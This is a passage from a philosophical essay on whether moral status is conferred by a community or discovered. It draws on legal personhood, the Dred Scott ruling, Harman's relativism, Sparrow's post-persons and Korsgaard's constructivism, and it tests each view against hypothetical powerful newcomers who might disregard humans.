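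Two legal cases show how bundles can differ. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a lawsuit against the ship itself. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law provides a defendant that courts can reach. If the owners don't appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues think courts could treat an AI that has outlived its owner similarly, by seizing its funds or shutting down its software.

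The other case is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which gained legal personhood in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, a living and indivisible whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. In Māori legal thought, the river has shaped the people's lives and identity for generations, and they owe it guardianship in return. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that feels a similar duty towards an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family probably wouldn't let someone delete the AI, even if assured that it would feel no pain.

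The ship shows that people can create a legal person for convenience, but it has little to do with moral status, since nobody thinks that selling a ship wrongs it. The river is a closer case because people owe it care, but it is an awkward example of conferral. The Māori already regarded the river as their ancestor before Parliament passed the act, and they saw the act as a belated acknowledgment of something true. Leibo and colleagues can describe the act as a useful compromise between two legal traditions, but that description leaves out why the Māori wanted it.

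Leibo and colleagues deny that personhood is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world for science or philosophy to uncover. They therefore offer no list of conditions that an AI must meet to be a person. They accept that constitutions and human-rights law have the authority to settle who is a legal person in a given jurisdiction and what follows from it. They regard such laws as support for their view, because people enacted them through recognised procedures.

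They also reject the label of relativism. In their view, relativists still believe in moral truths but tie them to particular cultures, whereas pragmatists ask which description is more useful rather than which is true. Following the philosopher William James, they discard any distinction that makes no practical difference.

The distinction between discovering a status and conferring one seems to pass James's test. If moral status is discovered, humans can tell the newcomers they are mistaken about it, but if it consists in norms backed by sanctions, humans can say only that their own norms are different. Humans could still criticise the newcomers' norms by human standards, as Leibo and colleagues allow, but the newcomers could also criticise human norms by theirs. And if humans were too weak to sanction the newcomers, it's hard to see how humans could have any rights against them on this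 account.

### Encounters and language

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, also hold that moral status comes from how people relate to a being. They oppose what they call the properties approach, in which someone takes a certain property to be enough for moral status, finds that an entity has it, and concludes that the entity has moral status. They ask how anyone could know which property matters, or whether the entity has it. In their view, people usually treat something as a "who" or a "what" first, and then discover in it the properties that seem to justify that treatment. Industrial farming, for example, defines animals as raw material for food and clothing.

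David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue for this view in different ways. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that ethics begins when another person faces us and calls for a response, before we know anything about what that person is. Gunkel extends this to animals and robots. Coeckelbergh asks what makes it possible to ascribe moral status. He argues that language, social relations and technology have already shaped how a robot appears to us before we ask whether it matters. Even calling it "just a machine" reflects a particular culture's way of thinking about machines.

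Gunkel differs from Leibo and colleagues on where obligations begin. They treat personhood as a tool that a society can redesign to solve its problems, and they concentrate on norms between strangers. Gunkel starts with a particular encounter, in which a person has to respond before considering what would be useful. If a widower feels that he can't abandon his household robot, Leibo and colleagues would ask what norms his community enforces and whether they reduce conflict. For Gunkel, the widower's encounter with the robot already raises an ethical question, regardless of what his community enforces.

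Coeckelbergh is closer to Leibo and colleagues, because he also draws on pragmatism and treats moral status as a problem to resolve in a social situation. But he focuses more on the background that shapes how people ascribe moral status than on designing new statuses, and nobody can step outside their language to choose a more useful one.

More recently, Coeckelbergh has argued that statements about moral status can help to create it, as a registrar's words help to create a marriage. *Is Moral Status Done with Words?* replies that individual declarations of moral status are likely to fail because they don't follow the conventions of moral discourse. A registrar's words work because everyone recognises the registrar's power to marry people, and nobody has a comparable power to pronounce that robots matter. Unlike a registrar, people who say that robots matter normally offer reasons and expect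 disagreement.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, raises a common objection to the relational approach. He argues that how we relate to something depends on its properties, so the approach still bases moral status on properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties do matter, but only as they appear to us within a relationship, because nobody has access to what a thing is in itself. The same reasoning would imply that my sister's headache depends on our relationship, which it doesn't, even though I have access to it only through what she says and does.

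Gunkel's position also contains a tension. If another being's presence obliges me before I have decided anything, my decision doesn't create the obligation. Gunkel would then be describing a demand people discover in an encounter rather than a standing they confer.

Critics also accuse the approach of relativism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer to call it pluralism, and they point out that moral status, once established, is a social fact that individuals can't alter at will. That gives moral status some stability within a community but doesn't settle disagreements between communities. Torrance would add that a whole community could still be wrong.

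### Whether the community makes the person

African philosophers have had a related debate about human beings. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in *Person and Community in African Traditional Thought* (1984) that in traditional African thought the community defines the person, whereas Western philosophers usually look for some feature of the individual, such as reason, will or memory. On this view a newborn is not yet fully a person but becomes one gradually, through initiation by the community and by taking on obligations, and can fail to become one. As evidence, Menkiti pointed to funerals, where mourning is brief for a small child and elaborate for an elder.

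Menkiti uses "person" partly as a term of praise, so a newborn who is not yet a person may still matter. But he did connect personhood with rights. He thought the duties of justice are owed to beings with a capacity for moral sense, even if they have not yet exercised it, and he objected to ascribing rights to animals on that basis. This part of his view does not treat moral status as ascribed. A child may need a community to develop the capacity for moral sense, but the community doesn't give the child that capacity by deciding that the child has it.

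The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied in *Person and Community in African Thought* (1992) that Menkiti had exaggerated the community's role. Gyekye agreed that humans are social by nature, but thought they are also naturally rational, capable of virtue and able to choose. The community discovers and nurtures these capacities but doesn't create them. People acquire a social position, habits and a character during their lives, but they must already be persons to do so. Speakers of Akan, a Ghanaian language, may say that a cruel man is "not a person". Gyekye took this as a criticism of the man's conduct that leaves his rights as a human being intact.

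Gyekye's argument about acquisition doesn't settle the matter. An immigrant must exist before she can acquire citizenship, but she need not already be a citizen. Similarly, a human being must exist before a community can confer moral status on them, but it doesn't follow that they already have it. Gyekye's claim about natural capacities is more promising, but he still needs a reason to think those capacities give a being moral status, just as Torrance needed one for suffering.

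Thaddeus Metz shows that a status can depend on relationships without anyone conferring it. In *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2012) he proposes that a being has moral status to the extent that it can take part in a communal relationship with ordinary humans, in which members think of themselves as "we", coordinate their lives, and care for and help one another. A being that can both give and receive this fellowship has full moral status. Many animals can only receive it, so their status is lower.

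For Metz, moral status depends on a capacity for relationships, whether or not anyone exercises it, so a castaway whom everyone has forgotten keeps full moral status despite having no actual relationships. Similarly, salt's solubility involves a relation to water, but a grain that never gets wet is still soluble. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's emphasis on relationships is therefore compatible with realism, and they need a separate argument to show that people's responses create moral status.

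Under Metz's theory, humans would keep their moral status even if the newcomers refused to have anything to do with them. But the newcomers could propose a rival theory that bases moral status on the capacity for fellowship with beings like themselves, which humans might lack. Metz would need to explain why moral status should depend on the capacity for relationships with humans instead.

### Deciding about embryos

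Governments sometimes have to settle how to treat a being while people still disagree about its moral status. After the first birth through in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what researchers should be allowed to do with human embryos. The Warnock Report (1984) observed that answers to the question of when personhood begins mix factual judgements with moral ones, even though the question looks factual. The committee therefore went straight to asking how it is right to treat an embryo.

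The Warnock Report recommended giving embryos some legal protection and allowing research on them for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Soon after that point, the primitive streak appears, which is the first sign of the body's axis, and the embryo can usually no longer split into twins. Three members of the committee dissented, opposing all research on embryos because of the embryo's potential to become a person. Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990.

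A realist can accept the committee's procedure. Legislatures let people vote at eighteen without thinking that the law makes anyone mature on that birthday. They need a clear rule, and a reasonable one will do. The committee's choice of question also didn't remove the issue of moral status. Whether it is right to destroy an embryo for research depends partly on whether the embryo matters for its own sake, and that was largely what the dissenters and their colleagues disagreed about.

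In *The Human Embryo Research Debates* (2001), the American ethicist Ronald Green argues that people decide an embryo's moral status rather than discover it. He says that biological changes are processes, so no single event marks the moment when status begins, as those who look for one assume. Fertilisation, for example, takes about a day, from the sperm's entry to the combining of the chromosomes. In Green's view, people have to choose which change is important, and they do so by weighing reasons, including how each possible boundary would affect patients, parents and others.

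Green is right that biology alone doesn't draw the line, but a gradual change can still have clear cases at either end. Night turns into day by degrees, and a town may have to decide when to switch off its street lamps, but noon is daytime whatever the town decides. Similarly, because an embryo develops gradually, people have to decide the borderline cases, but it doesn't follow that they also decide whether a ten-year-old has moral status.

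Green's argument faces a further problem if it is meant to cover everyone. The people who weigh the reasons count the interests of patients and parents because they already take patients and parents to matter. If an earlier decision gave patients and parents that status, we can ask whose interests counted in that decision. Eventually, either some beings mattered before anyone decided that they did, or the deciders simply counted themselves. The newcomers could follow the same procedure, counting only themselves, and conclude that humans don't matter.

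### Which machines people care about

Researchers can also study by experiment what leads people to ascribe moral status. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, recruited 1,163 people in the United States and showed them descriptions of AIs in pairs. Participants had to say which of the two it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices, and each description covered seven features from a list of eleven. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the chance that participants would choose an AI:

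| Feature of the AI | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent (compared with somewhat intelligent) | 8.4 |

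The figures compare an AI that has the feature "to a great extent" with one that doesn't have it at all, except where the table gives another comparison. The figure for intelligence is therefore not directly comparable with most of the others. The eleventh feature was the AI's purpose. Participants were more protective of AIs built for companionship than of those built for business, entertainment or experiments.

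Four of the five largest effects came from features that make an AI pleasant to deal with. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening and so grant moral consideration only to those that seem to mean well. However, the choices were hypothetical and the sample was not nationally representative. Participants also had to choose one AI from every pair, so the results show which AIs they favoured, not whether they thought any AI mattered very much.

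Some of these features would be strange grounds for moral status. Infants make no moral judgements, and few people would say on reflection that it is worse to harm a being because it has a human shape. Ladak and colleagues distinguish moral consideration from an AI's "true moral status", and they do not treat their results as a guide to which AIs have the latter. Like Torrance, they note that people could waste resources on AIs that have no moral status. That worry makes sense only if people can ascribe moral status to something that lacks it.

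### From ascribing a status to having it

Evidence about how people ascribe moral status doesn't show that moral status consists in that ascription. As late as the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns could feel pain as older patients do. Medical training and custom shaped these views, which later changed. A sociologist could have described all this accurately without showing that babies' pain consisted in doctors' recognising it.

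The evidence for the ascription view does not settle the question either. Leibo and colleagues point out that Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as legal persons, and that classical Confucian thought gave responsibilities priority over individual rights. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh may be right that people often decide how to treat a being before they consider its properties. But we would expect varied practices and hasty judgements whether communities create moral status or try to detect it and often fail.

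To get from these facts to the ascription view, its defenders must also assume that nothing beyond people's responses makes those responses correct or incorrect. That assumption is plausible for money, but moral status seems different, because someone who knows exactly how a community treats crabs, robots or foreigners can still ask whether it ought to treat them that way. Defenders of ascription may reply that this person is only applying other norms, perhaps those of their own community.

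## Whether a community can be wrong about who has moral status

The reply that a critic is only applying other norms is hardest to accept when the community practised slavery. The objection runs as follows:

1. If moral status consists in ascription by one's community, then people whom a society enslaved and regarded as property had no moral status there.
2. They did have moral status there.
3. So moral status does not consist in ascription by one's community.

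The second premise is only that enslaved people mattered for their own sake, so that their owners had reason not to treat them as they did. A defender might object that this assumes realism, but constructivists believe it too. So do most people who hold the ascription view, which is why the argument is awkward for them. Because the premise does not depend on realism, the argument cannot establish realism, even if it succeeds.

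### The Dred Scott judgment

Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose master took him to live in Illinois, a free state, and later in a free territory. The National Archives' *Dred Scott* recounts that he and his wife, Harriet, spent years suing for their freedom, arguing that they had lived where slavery was illegal. They lost in a federal court in Missouri, and Scott appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court.

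The Supreme Court ruled against Dred Scott in March 1857 by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the descendants of enslaved Africans, including those born free, could not be citizens of the United States, so Scott had no right to sue in a federal court. He also held that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* reproduces parts of the opinions.

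Neither ruling is a claim that Black people did not matter morally. Taney wrote that it was not the court's business to decide whether the laws were just. His most notorious words, that Black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect", describe what white people thought when the United States was founded. He wrote that they regarded this as "an axiom in morals as well as in politics". He then used that view to decide what the Constitution meant.

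The objection to the ascription view depends on this description of whom a community took to matter, and Taney exaggerated how far people agreed. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent that Black citizens could vote in five of the thirteen original states. South Carolina's delegates tried in 1778 to restrict the privileges of citizenship to white people, but only two states voted for the change and eight voted against it. Torrance notes that where a society is divided about who matters, his opponents can report the division. But the objection requires only one community that Taney described accurately, perhaps a county run by slaveholders.

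The dissents also show that someone can accept that the law confers legal status but deny that it confers moral status. Curtis argued that slavery was contrary to natural right and that only local law created it. Justice John McLean wrote that "all slavery has its origin in power, and is against right". On their view, a legislature could make a man a slave without making it right to own him.

### The community's own principles

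Defenders of ascription can reply that slaveholding Americans were wrong by their own standards, since they had declared that all men are created equal. If a community ascribes moral status through the general principles it accepts, enslaved people had that status and their owners failed to apply the principle of equality.

Gilbert Harman gives this reply a more careful form in *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), a Spanish translation of a 1975 essay. He thinks morality arises from implicit agreements, in which each person intends to act in certain ways provided others do too. He imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but where other parts of the moral agreement count against it. People don't notice the conflict because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Once somebody exposes the myth, the agreement gives the owners reason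 to free their slaves.

Taney saw a similar conflict and resolved it the other way. He conceded that the words of the Declaration of Independence would seem to include the whole human family. But its framers lived with slavery, so on that reading they would have been flagrantly inconsistent, and he thought them too honourable for that. He concluded that they had never meant to include Black people. This removed the inconsistency by narrowing the principle to fit the practice, but changing the practice, as abolitionists wanted, would have removed it too. A defender of ascription therefore has to explain why the principle, and not the practice, shows whom the community really took to matter.

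Harman also describes a society in which nothing in the moral agreement counts against slavery. Its members could learn every relevant fact without discovering any inconsistency. They would have reason to change only if, say, their slaves rebelled or a foreign power threatened them. Harman doubts that such a society is likely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether they were born slave or free. But he admits that people tolerate much arbitrariness. They find it hard to justify avoiding cruelty to humans while allowing it to animals, yet they have only weak concern for animals and use them in ways they would never use people.

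Harman would call this second society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there. But he thinks it would be inappropriate to say that it was morally wrong *of* the owners to keep slaves, because that would imply that they had reasons not to. This is a serious problem for an account of moral status, because moral status consists in others having such reasons. If the community's own principles are the only standard, the people enslaved in this society have no moral status there, and the objection applies again.

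### Later and wider communities

The Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments overturned the Dred Scott decision after the Civil War. According to DocsTeach, they abolished slavery and made everyone born in the United States a citizen. Someone might therefore say that Scott had moral status because a later community recognised people like him.

The amendments did not make Scott a citizen in 1857. If moral status works like citizenship, later recognition came too late to give him moral status. If later recognition instead applies retroactively, then whether Scott mattered in 1857 depended on events that had not yet happened. If the defenders of slavery had won the war and persuaded every later generation, he would not have mattered. Nobody alive today could be sure of mattering either, since a future community, possibly one of the newcomers, might decide otherwise.

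Appealing to a wider community helps only if that community has better opinions. Taney claimed that the whole "civilized portion of the white race" agreed about Black people, and he cited the history of every European nation as evidence. If he had been right, consulting Europe would only have confirmed the slaveholders' view.

On a more modest version, we are judging the past by our present standards. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman compares right and wrong to motion: he may be still relative to his surroundings while an observer on Saturn correctly says that he is moving. Similarly, "Scott had moral status" could be true relative to our standards, and a defender of ascription could say it sincerely. But a slaveholder's denial would also have been true relative to his own standards. Most people who condemn slavery think the slaveholder was mistaken, but on this version he was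 not.

### What works better

Leibo and colleagues would not ask whether enslaved people really had moral status. They think critics of a community's norms can produce evidence of the harm those norms do. They also offer a practical defence of human dignity. Societies have learned from painful experience that once people can describe a group as a mere means to something else, they can very easily justify making that group suffer. A rule against describing anyone this way protects people from cruelty, whether or not it corresponds to any moral fact.

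Slavery worked well for some people. McLean observed that leading men in both the South and the North once expected it to die out, until growing demand for cotton and sugar made slave labour more valuable. If only the owners' interests count, their norms worked. A pragmatist who wants to call those norms a failure has to count the suffering of the enslaved people, and the obvious reason to count it is that those people mattered.

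Pragmatists can answer that they don't need this reason. They care about the suffering, and they can try to make others care by describing it. Describing it may well change a slaveholder's mind better than an argument about moral facts would. But pragmatists who answer this way give up the claim that a slaveholder who heard the description and still did not care was wrong about anything.

Leibo and colleagues also assume that any theory is "untenable" if it declares most people irrational or immoral. They point out that a community is much more likely to reject a supposed moral truth than to abandon its way of life. The principle may be good advice for a reformer, but as a test of moral theories it would have counted against abolitionism wherever most people approved of slavery. A pragmatist could reply that abolition eventually proved more useful, but abolitionists needed to know whether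 they were right before they won.

### What people would ascribe under better conditions

Another reply is that people have moral status if their community *would* treat them as having it after correcting its factual errors and making its principles consistent, whatever its actual opinions. This allows that a society that relies on a myth can be wrong about who has moral status. A slaveholder who knew his slaves could think and feel as he did, and who applied his own principles consistently, might recognise that they mattered.

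Correcting factual errors and inconsistencies doesn't help with Harman's second society, whose members have none. To reach the right answer there, a defender of the theory would have to add a condition, such as impartiality. But an impartial judge gives fair weight to everyone who matters, and the theory was supposed to establish who matters. The defender could instead require judges to consider everyone who can suffer, or everyone who can reason. But then a feature of the individual determines whose interests count before the judges decide anything.

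This version also gives up the comparison with money and citizenship. Nobody becomes a citizen because an imaginary parliament would have naturalised them. If the improved community is also imaginary, it confers no status, and its verdict has authority only because of the reasoning behind it, which makes this version close to constructivism.

### Who belongs to the community

Enslaved people did not regard themselves as property, and they knew that they and their children mattered. The 1860 census counted more enslaved people than free people in South Carolina. If everyone there belonged to the community whose opinion settles moral status, it is far from clear that the community denied enslaved people that status.

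A defender of ascription could welcome this result and reject the objection's first premise. The ascription view would then imply that enslaved people had moral status after all. But the defender must first show that enslaved people's opinions count, which raises the same difficulty as Green's account of embryos. If their opinions count because enslaved people already mattered, ascription cannot be what made them matter. If their opinions count only when the community's existing members admit them, the slaveholders could exclude them.

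Taney's opinion shows how the exclusion can work. To decide who "the people of the United States" were, he asked whom Americans had recognised as members when they separated from Britain, and he looked for the answer in the laws white legislators had made and the opinions white men had held. Curtis replied that Black voters had been among those who established the Constitution, so they could not be outsiders whom its founders had declined to admit. The two judges could not have settled their dispute by asking the people whose recognition was relevant, because they disagreed about who those people were.

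A defender might do better to identify the community without mentioning morality. Linguists can identify Portuguese speakers without deciding who has moral status, and a social scientist could likewise identify the people whose approval and punishment keep a set of norms in place. This avoids the circle, but in a slave society those people are mostly the ones who control physical punishment and the courts. Enslaved people had norms of their own but little power to enforce them on their owners. Taney wrote that Black people had only such rights as "those who held the power" might choose to grant them, and a defender who identifies the community this way has to say much the same about moral status.

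Alternatively, one place might contain several communities, so that an enslaved woman has moral status in her own community and none in her owner's. That is probably a fair description of how people treated her. But on this view, her owner made no mistake when he sold her children, because he was following the norms of a community in which they did not matter.

A being can have moral status without belonging to the community that ascribes it. Infants, for example, take no part in making norms, but adults still treat them as mattering. On the ascription view, though, such outsiders have moral status only because the members have decided to include them. *Postmodernist Bourgeois Liberalism* (Rorty, 1983) considers a child found wandering in the woods, the last survivor of a slaughtered nation. Critics object that, on Rorty's view, she has no share in human dignity. He answers that it doesn't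 follow that anyone may treat her like an animal, because his own community has a tradition of taking in such strangers and restoring their dignity. She is lucky that the people who destroyed her nation did not find her first, because Rorty could not have appealed to any tradition of theirs.

### When the newcomers disagree

Suppose humans treat one another as having moral status, and the newcomers have a settled practice of treating humans as raw material. On the ascription view, the newcomers have not discovered anything that humans missed. They may understand human brains perfectly, but there is no further fact about human moral status to find. Similarly, a foreign economist could predict a currency's collapse but could not discover that its banknotes had never been money. If the newcomers announced that humans had always been wrong to believe in their own moral status, the newcomers would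 be mistaken about what moral status is.

Humans could not accuse the newcomers of a mistake either. In a similar case in Harman's essay, intelligent beings from space land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. Harman thinks we would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, but it would be odd to say they *ought* not to attack us. He assumes that reason alone gives nobody a motive to spare others. Kantians deny this.

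Harman has put a version of this case to his students in which the visitors are invulnerable Martians who have no reason at all to refrain from harming people. Some students agree that the Martians would not be wrong to harm people. Others insist that they would be, and some of these say they cannot see how the Martians could lack a moral reason to refrain. Harman takes that reply as strong evidence that a student is not a relativist. The dispute is over whether the Martians could lack such a reason. If humans have moral status, everyone has some reason to spare them, so a realist should not accept Harman's description of the Martians.

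Harman's account of where moral agreements come from is even less encouraging for humans. He argues that people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help because their morality reflects a bargain between the strong and the weak. Both gain from an agreement not to harm one another, but the strong would lose by an agreement to give as much help as possible, so they settle on a strict rule against harm and a weaker one about help. Invulnerable newcomers would gain nothing from a human promise not to harm them, so they would have no reason to accept even the rule against harm. Humans would then be in the position that Harman gives to animals. They could rely only on the newcomers' dislike of arbitrary distinctions, and the same dislike in humans has done little to protect pigs.

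Leibo and colleagues accept that when groups want different norms, the norm that prevails can change with their power and numbers. Suppose the newcomers govern the Earth and raise human children under their own norms. After several generations, no human remembers thinking that humans matter. On the ascription view, humans lost their moral status when the community that gave it to them disappeared. The view also implies that nobody has made an error at any stage, including the humans who now think the newcomers may kill them for convenience.

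Moral facts would not stop the newcomers either, but a realist can say that the victims still matter and that the newcomers are wronging them. Rorty was willing to give up that claim. In a passage from 1989 that Public Seminar (2019) quotes, he discusses O'Brien, the official who tortures the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In Rorty's view, Orwell had no answer to O'Brien and wasn't looking for one; he "simply views him as dangerous and as possible", not as "blind to moral facts". This view gives humans a reason to prepare for the newcomers, but no complaint that the newcomers would have reason to accept.

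### Practices that leave humans out

Superior beings might exclude humans without any hostility. On Allen Buchanan's account, moral status depends on being able to reason about what to do and to take part in practices of mutual accountability, in which people ask one another for justifications and give them. Buchanan suggested that post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, might develop forms of cooperation too demanding for ordinary humans, and might then have extra civil and political rights. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Robert Sparrow (2012) argues that the consequences could be worse. Post-persons might come to hold one another accountable through these new forms of cooperation, and to treat the ability to take part in them as the test of whether anyone can reason at all.

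Adults already do something similar to children. A six-year-old can give reasons and object to unfairness, but adults do not count her as a full participant because her abilities fall short of what they require. Sparrow imagines creatures that live for 100,000 years and see humans as gadflies, unable to hold a thought long enough to reason. Others might communicate through direct links between their brains and struggle to find a coherent moral claim in human speech. He thinks such beings might *justifiably* reconsider whether humans belong to Kant's "kingdom of ends", the ideal community of rational beings who respect one another.

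The comparison with children doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Adults don't let a six-year-old sign contracts or sit on a jury, but they think killing her is at least as wrong as killing an adult. If the newcomers treated humans as decent adults treat children, humans would lose much of their say in how they lived but keep their protection against being killed or used. Exclusion from a practice of accountability would threaten their moral status only if that status depended on taking part in it.

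If moral status depended on *actually* taking part in moral discussion, a powerful group could remove people's status by refusing to listen to them. The Supreme Court refused to recognize Dred Scott as a citizen with a right to sue, although he had plainly shown he could make a claim by spending years doing so. The refusal limited what he could do in court but didn't affect his ability to reason.

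If moral status depends instead on the *capacity* to reason and give justifications, humans keep their status when the newcomers arrive. A woman who could keep promises and answer criticism before they came can still do both afterwards. She would lose her status only if the required level of ability rose with that of the best reasoners around. Her claim not to be killed would then depend on who else existed, much as whether she is tall depends on whom she is compared with.

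Sparrow's argument for taking this possibility seriously is that what humans count as practical reasoning already reflects their own form of life and basic needs, so they may have set the required level where it suits them. But the newcomers' standard would reflect their form of life too, and a creature that lives for 100,000 years is not obviously neutral about how long a thought should last. If neither standard is neutral, the newcomers' use of a higher one shows that they will treat humans differently, but not that humans have lost anything that gave them moral status.

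Status and treatment are much harder to distinguish on the ascription view. If the newcomers stop treating humans as beings they owe justifications to, then on this view humans have no moral status among the newcomers, and there is no further fact about status that the newcomers could have got wrong.

Sparrow thinks it is more important to ask what post-persons would probably do than what they would be justified in doing. He bases his prediction on how humans treat animals, including primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. He also suspects that mistreating animals helps to mark humans as a superior class, with "the human" defined against "the animal". Taney similarly read early American marriage laws as evidence that white people had meant to put a permanent barrier between themselves and the people they enslaved. If Sparrow is right, post-persons might treat humans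 badly partly to show one another that they are not human, and they would not need a theory of moral status to do so.

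## Moral status as a commitment of practical reason

Constructivists think that making plans, arguing with others and judging some choices better than others may commit a being to recognising that humans matter. Post-persons who mistreated humans would still do these things, even if they had no theory of moral status. If so, humans could accuse them of a mistake, which the ascription view doesn't allow. The mistake would lie in the post-persons' own reasoning, so humans would not have to appeal, as realists do, to a moral fact independent of everyone's standpoint.

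### Conclusions that nobody decrees

Suppose Maria intends to catch the nine o'clock train, and her only way of getting to the station is a forty-minute walk. She ought to leave by twenty past eight, even if she hasn't worked this out and her whole family assures her that half past is early enough. This follows from her plan and the facts, not from anyone's decree, so it was true before anyone thought of it. But it still depends on Maria, because it would stop being true if she decided to stay at home.

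According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists think that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Some emphasise agreement, while others emphasise what follows from a single agent's standpoint. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, take the core intuition to be that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. On that version, the newcomers' announcement is false if their own commitments, together with the facts about humans, imply that humans matter. Surveying the newcomers' opinions wouldn't reveal whether they do imply this, just as surveying Maria's family wouldn't reveal when she should leave.

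Maria can escape the conclusion by giving up her plan. Kantian constructivists think that some commitments are different, because every agent has them simply by reasoning about what to do. Humean constructivists think that an agent's commitments depend on what that agent happens to value.

Critics raise a version of the Euthyphro question against both views. If nothing constrains the agent's reasoning, its conclusions are arbitrary. If something does, the constraint looks like a normative fact that nobody constructed. Constructivists answer that the constraints are the standards of reasoning itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill accepts that any defence of these standards must be circular, since people can defend them only by reasoning. This circularity is easier to accept for a rule such as "take the means to your ends" than for "treat other rational beings as mattering", which looks like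 a moral belief. A Kantian has to show that the moral belief follows from something less controversial.

### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher known for her work on Kant, has made the best-known attempt. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, revises an argument she first published in 1986. "Humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's ends rationally, so a member of another species could have it. In outline, the argument runs:

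1. A rational agent cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most of an agent's ends are things the agent happens to want, and these are not good in themselves.
3. So the agent takes them to be good because they matter to the agent.
4. To treat what matters to someone as worth pursuing, just because it matters to them, is to value that person.
5. So agents who pursue their own ends value themselves.
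6. They claim this standing as rational beings, and every other rational being can claim it on the same ground.
7. So they must recognise every rational being as an end, someone whose choices deserve respect and help.

Suppose Elena practises the cello every evening because she has always wanted to play it. Nothing about the universe requires her to play, but she treats the fact that it matters to her as enough to justify the effort. Korsgaard thinks this shows that Elena takes herself to matter.

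A realist will reject the second step, at least for some ends. Someone who takes a painkiller may think the pain was bad in itself, and Elena may think music is good whether or not she likes it. Korsgaard objects that realists assume such values exist without explaining why those values have authority over anyone. The argument is therefore most useful to someone who has already given up realism but still thinks some things are worth doing.

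The fourth step replaces a weaker one. Korsgaard used to argue that since our power of choice is the condition of all value, it must be valuable itself. Critics replied that a condition need not share the feature it makes possible, just as sunlight makes plants grow but doesn't itself grow. She no longer relies on the general principle. She now says that valuing people just consists in treating their interests or choices as worth promoting or respecting, and Elena already does this for herself. This is an improvement, though some critics still suspect that the argument depends on an unstated realist premise about the value of humanity.

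Korsgaard also gives a version of the argument that starts from what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as nurse, parent or citizen. *Valuing humanity* reconstructs its opening steps. Reflective agents need reasons to act. No action is valuable as such, so an action can seem rational only if one of the agent's practical identities requires it. A nurse might keep a patient's secret because that is part of being a nurse. She could give up nursing, but she couldn't give up every such identity and still have reasons to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that the nurse must also value herself more basically, as a being who needs reasons and gives them to herself.

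This is meant to rule out a life organised entirely around a narrower loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mafioso, who cannot justify his conduct by principles that hold for everyone and so, on Korsgaard's view, fails as a rational agent. A newcomer who valued itself only as a member of its own kind would fail in the same way. But the mafioso might be coherent and wicked, unless Korsgaard can show that valuing himself commits him to valuing his victims.

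### From my value to yours

Readers have often asked Korsgaard why a person couldn't value only their own humanity. She replies that the question confuses a valuable property with a normative standing. If I prize my intelligence, I may avoid drugs that damage the brain and solve mathematical problems to sharpen it, perhaps without caring about anyone else's intelligence. But citizenship is a normative standing. If I say that I may vote because I am a citizen, and you reply that you are a citizen too, I can't answer that only my citizenship counts.

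On this reading, Elena claims something like a vote. When she chooses to play the cello, she exercises the standing to make an end worth pursuing. She has this standing because she is a rational being, so other rational beings have it too. Korsgaard also uses the comparison to explain how people wrong one another. In her view, using force on someone is like taking away their vote, while deceiving or coercing them is like tampering with their ballot.

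The comparison works only if pursuing an end involves claiming a standing that others must respect. A goalkeeper has a reason to keep the ball out of her own goal. She can consistently accept that the opposing goalkeeper has the same reason to protect his, even though she has no reason to protect it herself. An egoist could treat all reasons this way, accepting that everyone has reason to pursue their own ends but denying that anyone has reason to respect anyone else's.

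Korsgaard answers that we do make claims on others. When we choose an end, we expect others not to interfere, and even to help when we are in need. We also make claims on our own future selves. Someone who decides to write a book commits herself to working on it even on mornings when she would rather do something else. To give up that commitment, she has to change her mind about whether the book is worth writing.

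The claim on a future self doesn't help much against the egoist, because the person who made the plan is the person it binds. The claim on others is more promising. Korsgaard has also used the example of someone tormenting a stranger, who asks him how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think the person doing it had a reason to stop. If that reason comes simply from his being a person, he has the same reason to stop tormenting the stranger now.

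Korsgaard goes further, arguing that we already acknowledge the stranger as someone when we understand the stranger's words at all. But understanding people's words seems to show only that we recognise them as speakers, not that their wishes give us reasons. A chess player, for example, can understand an opponent who begs her not to take his queen, and take it anyway.

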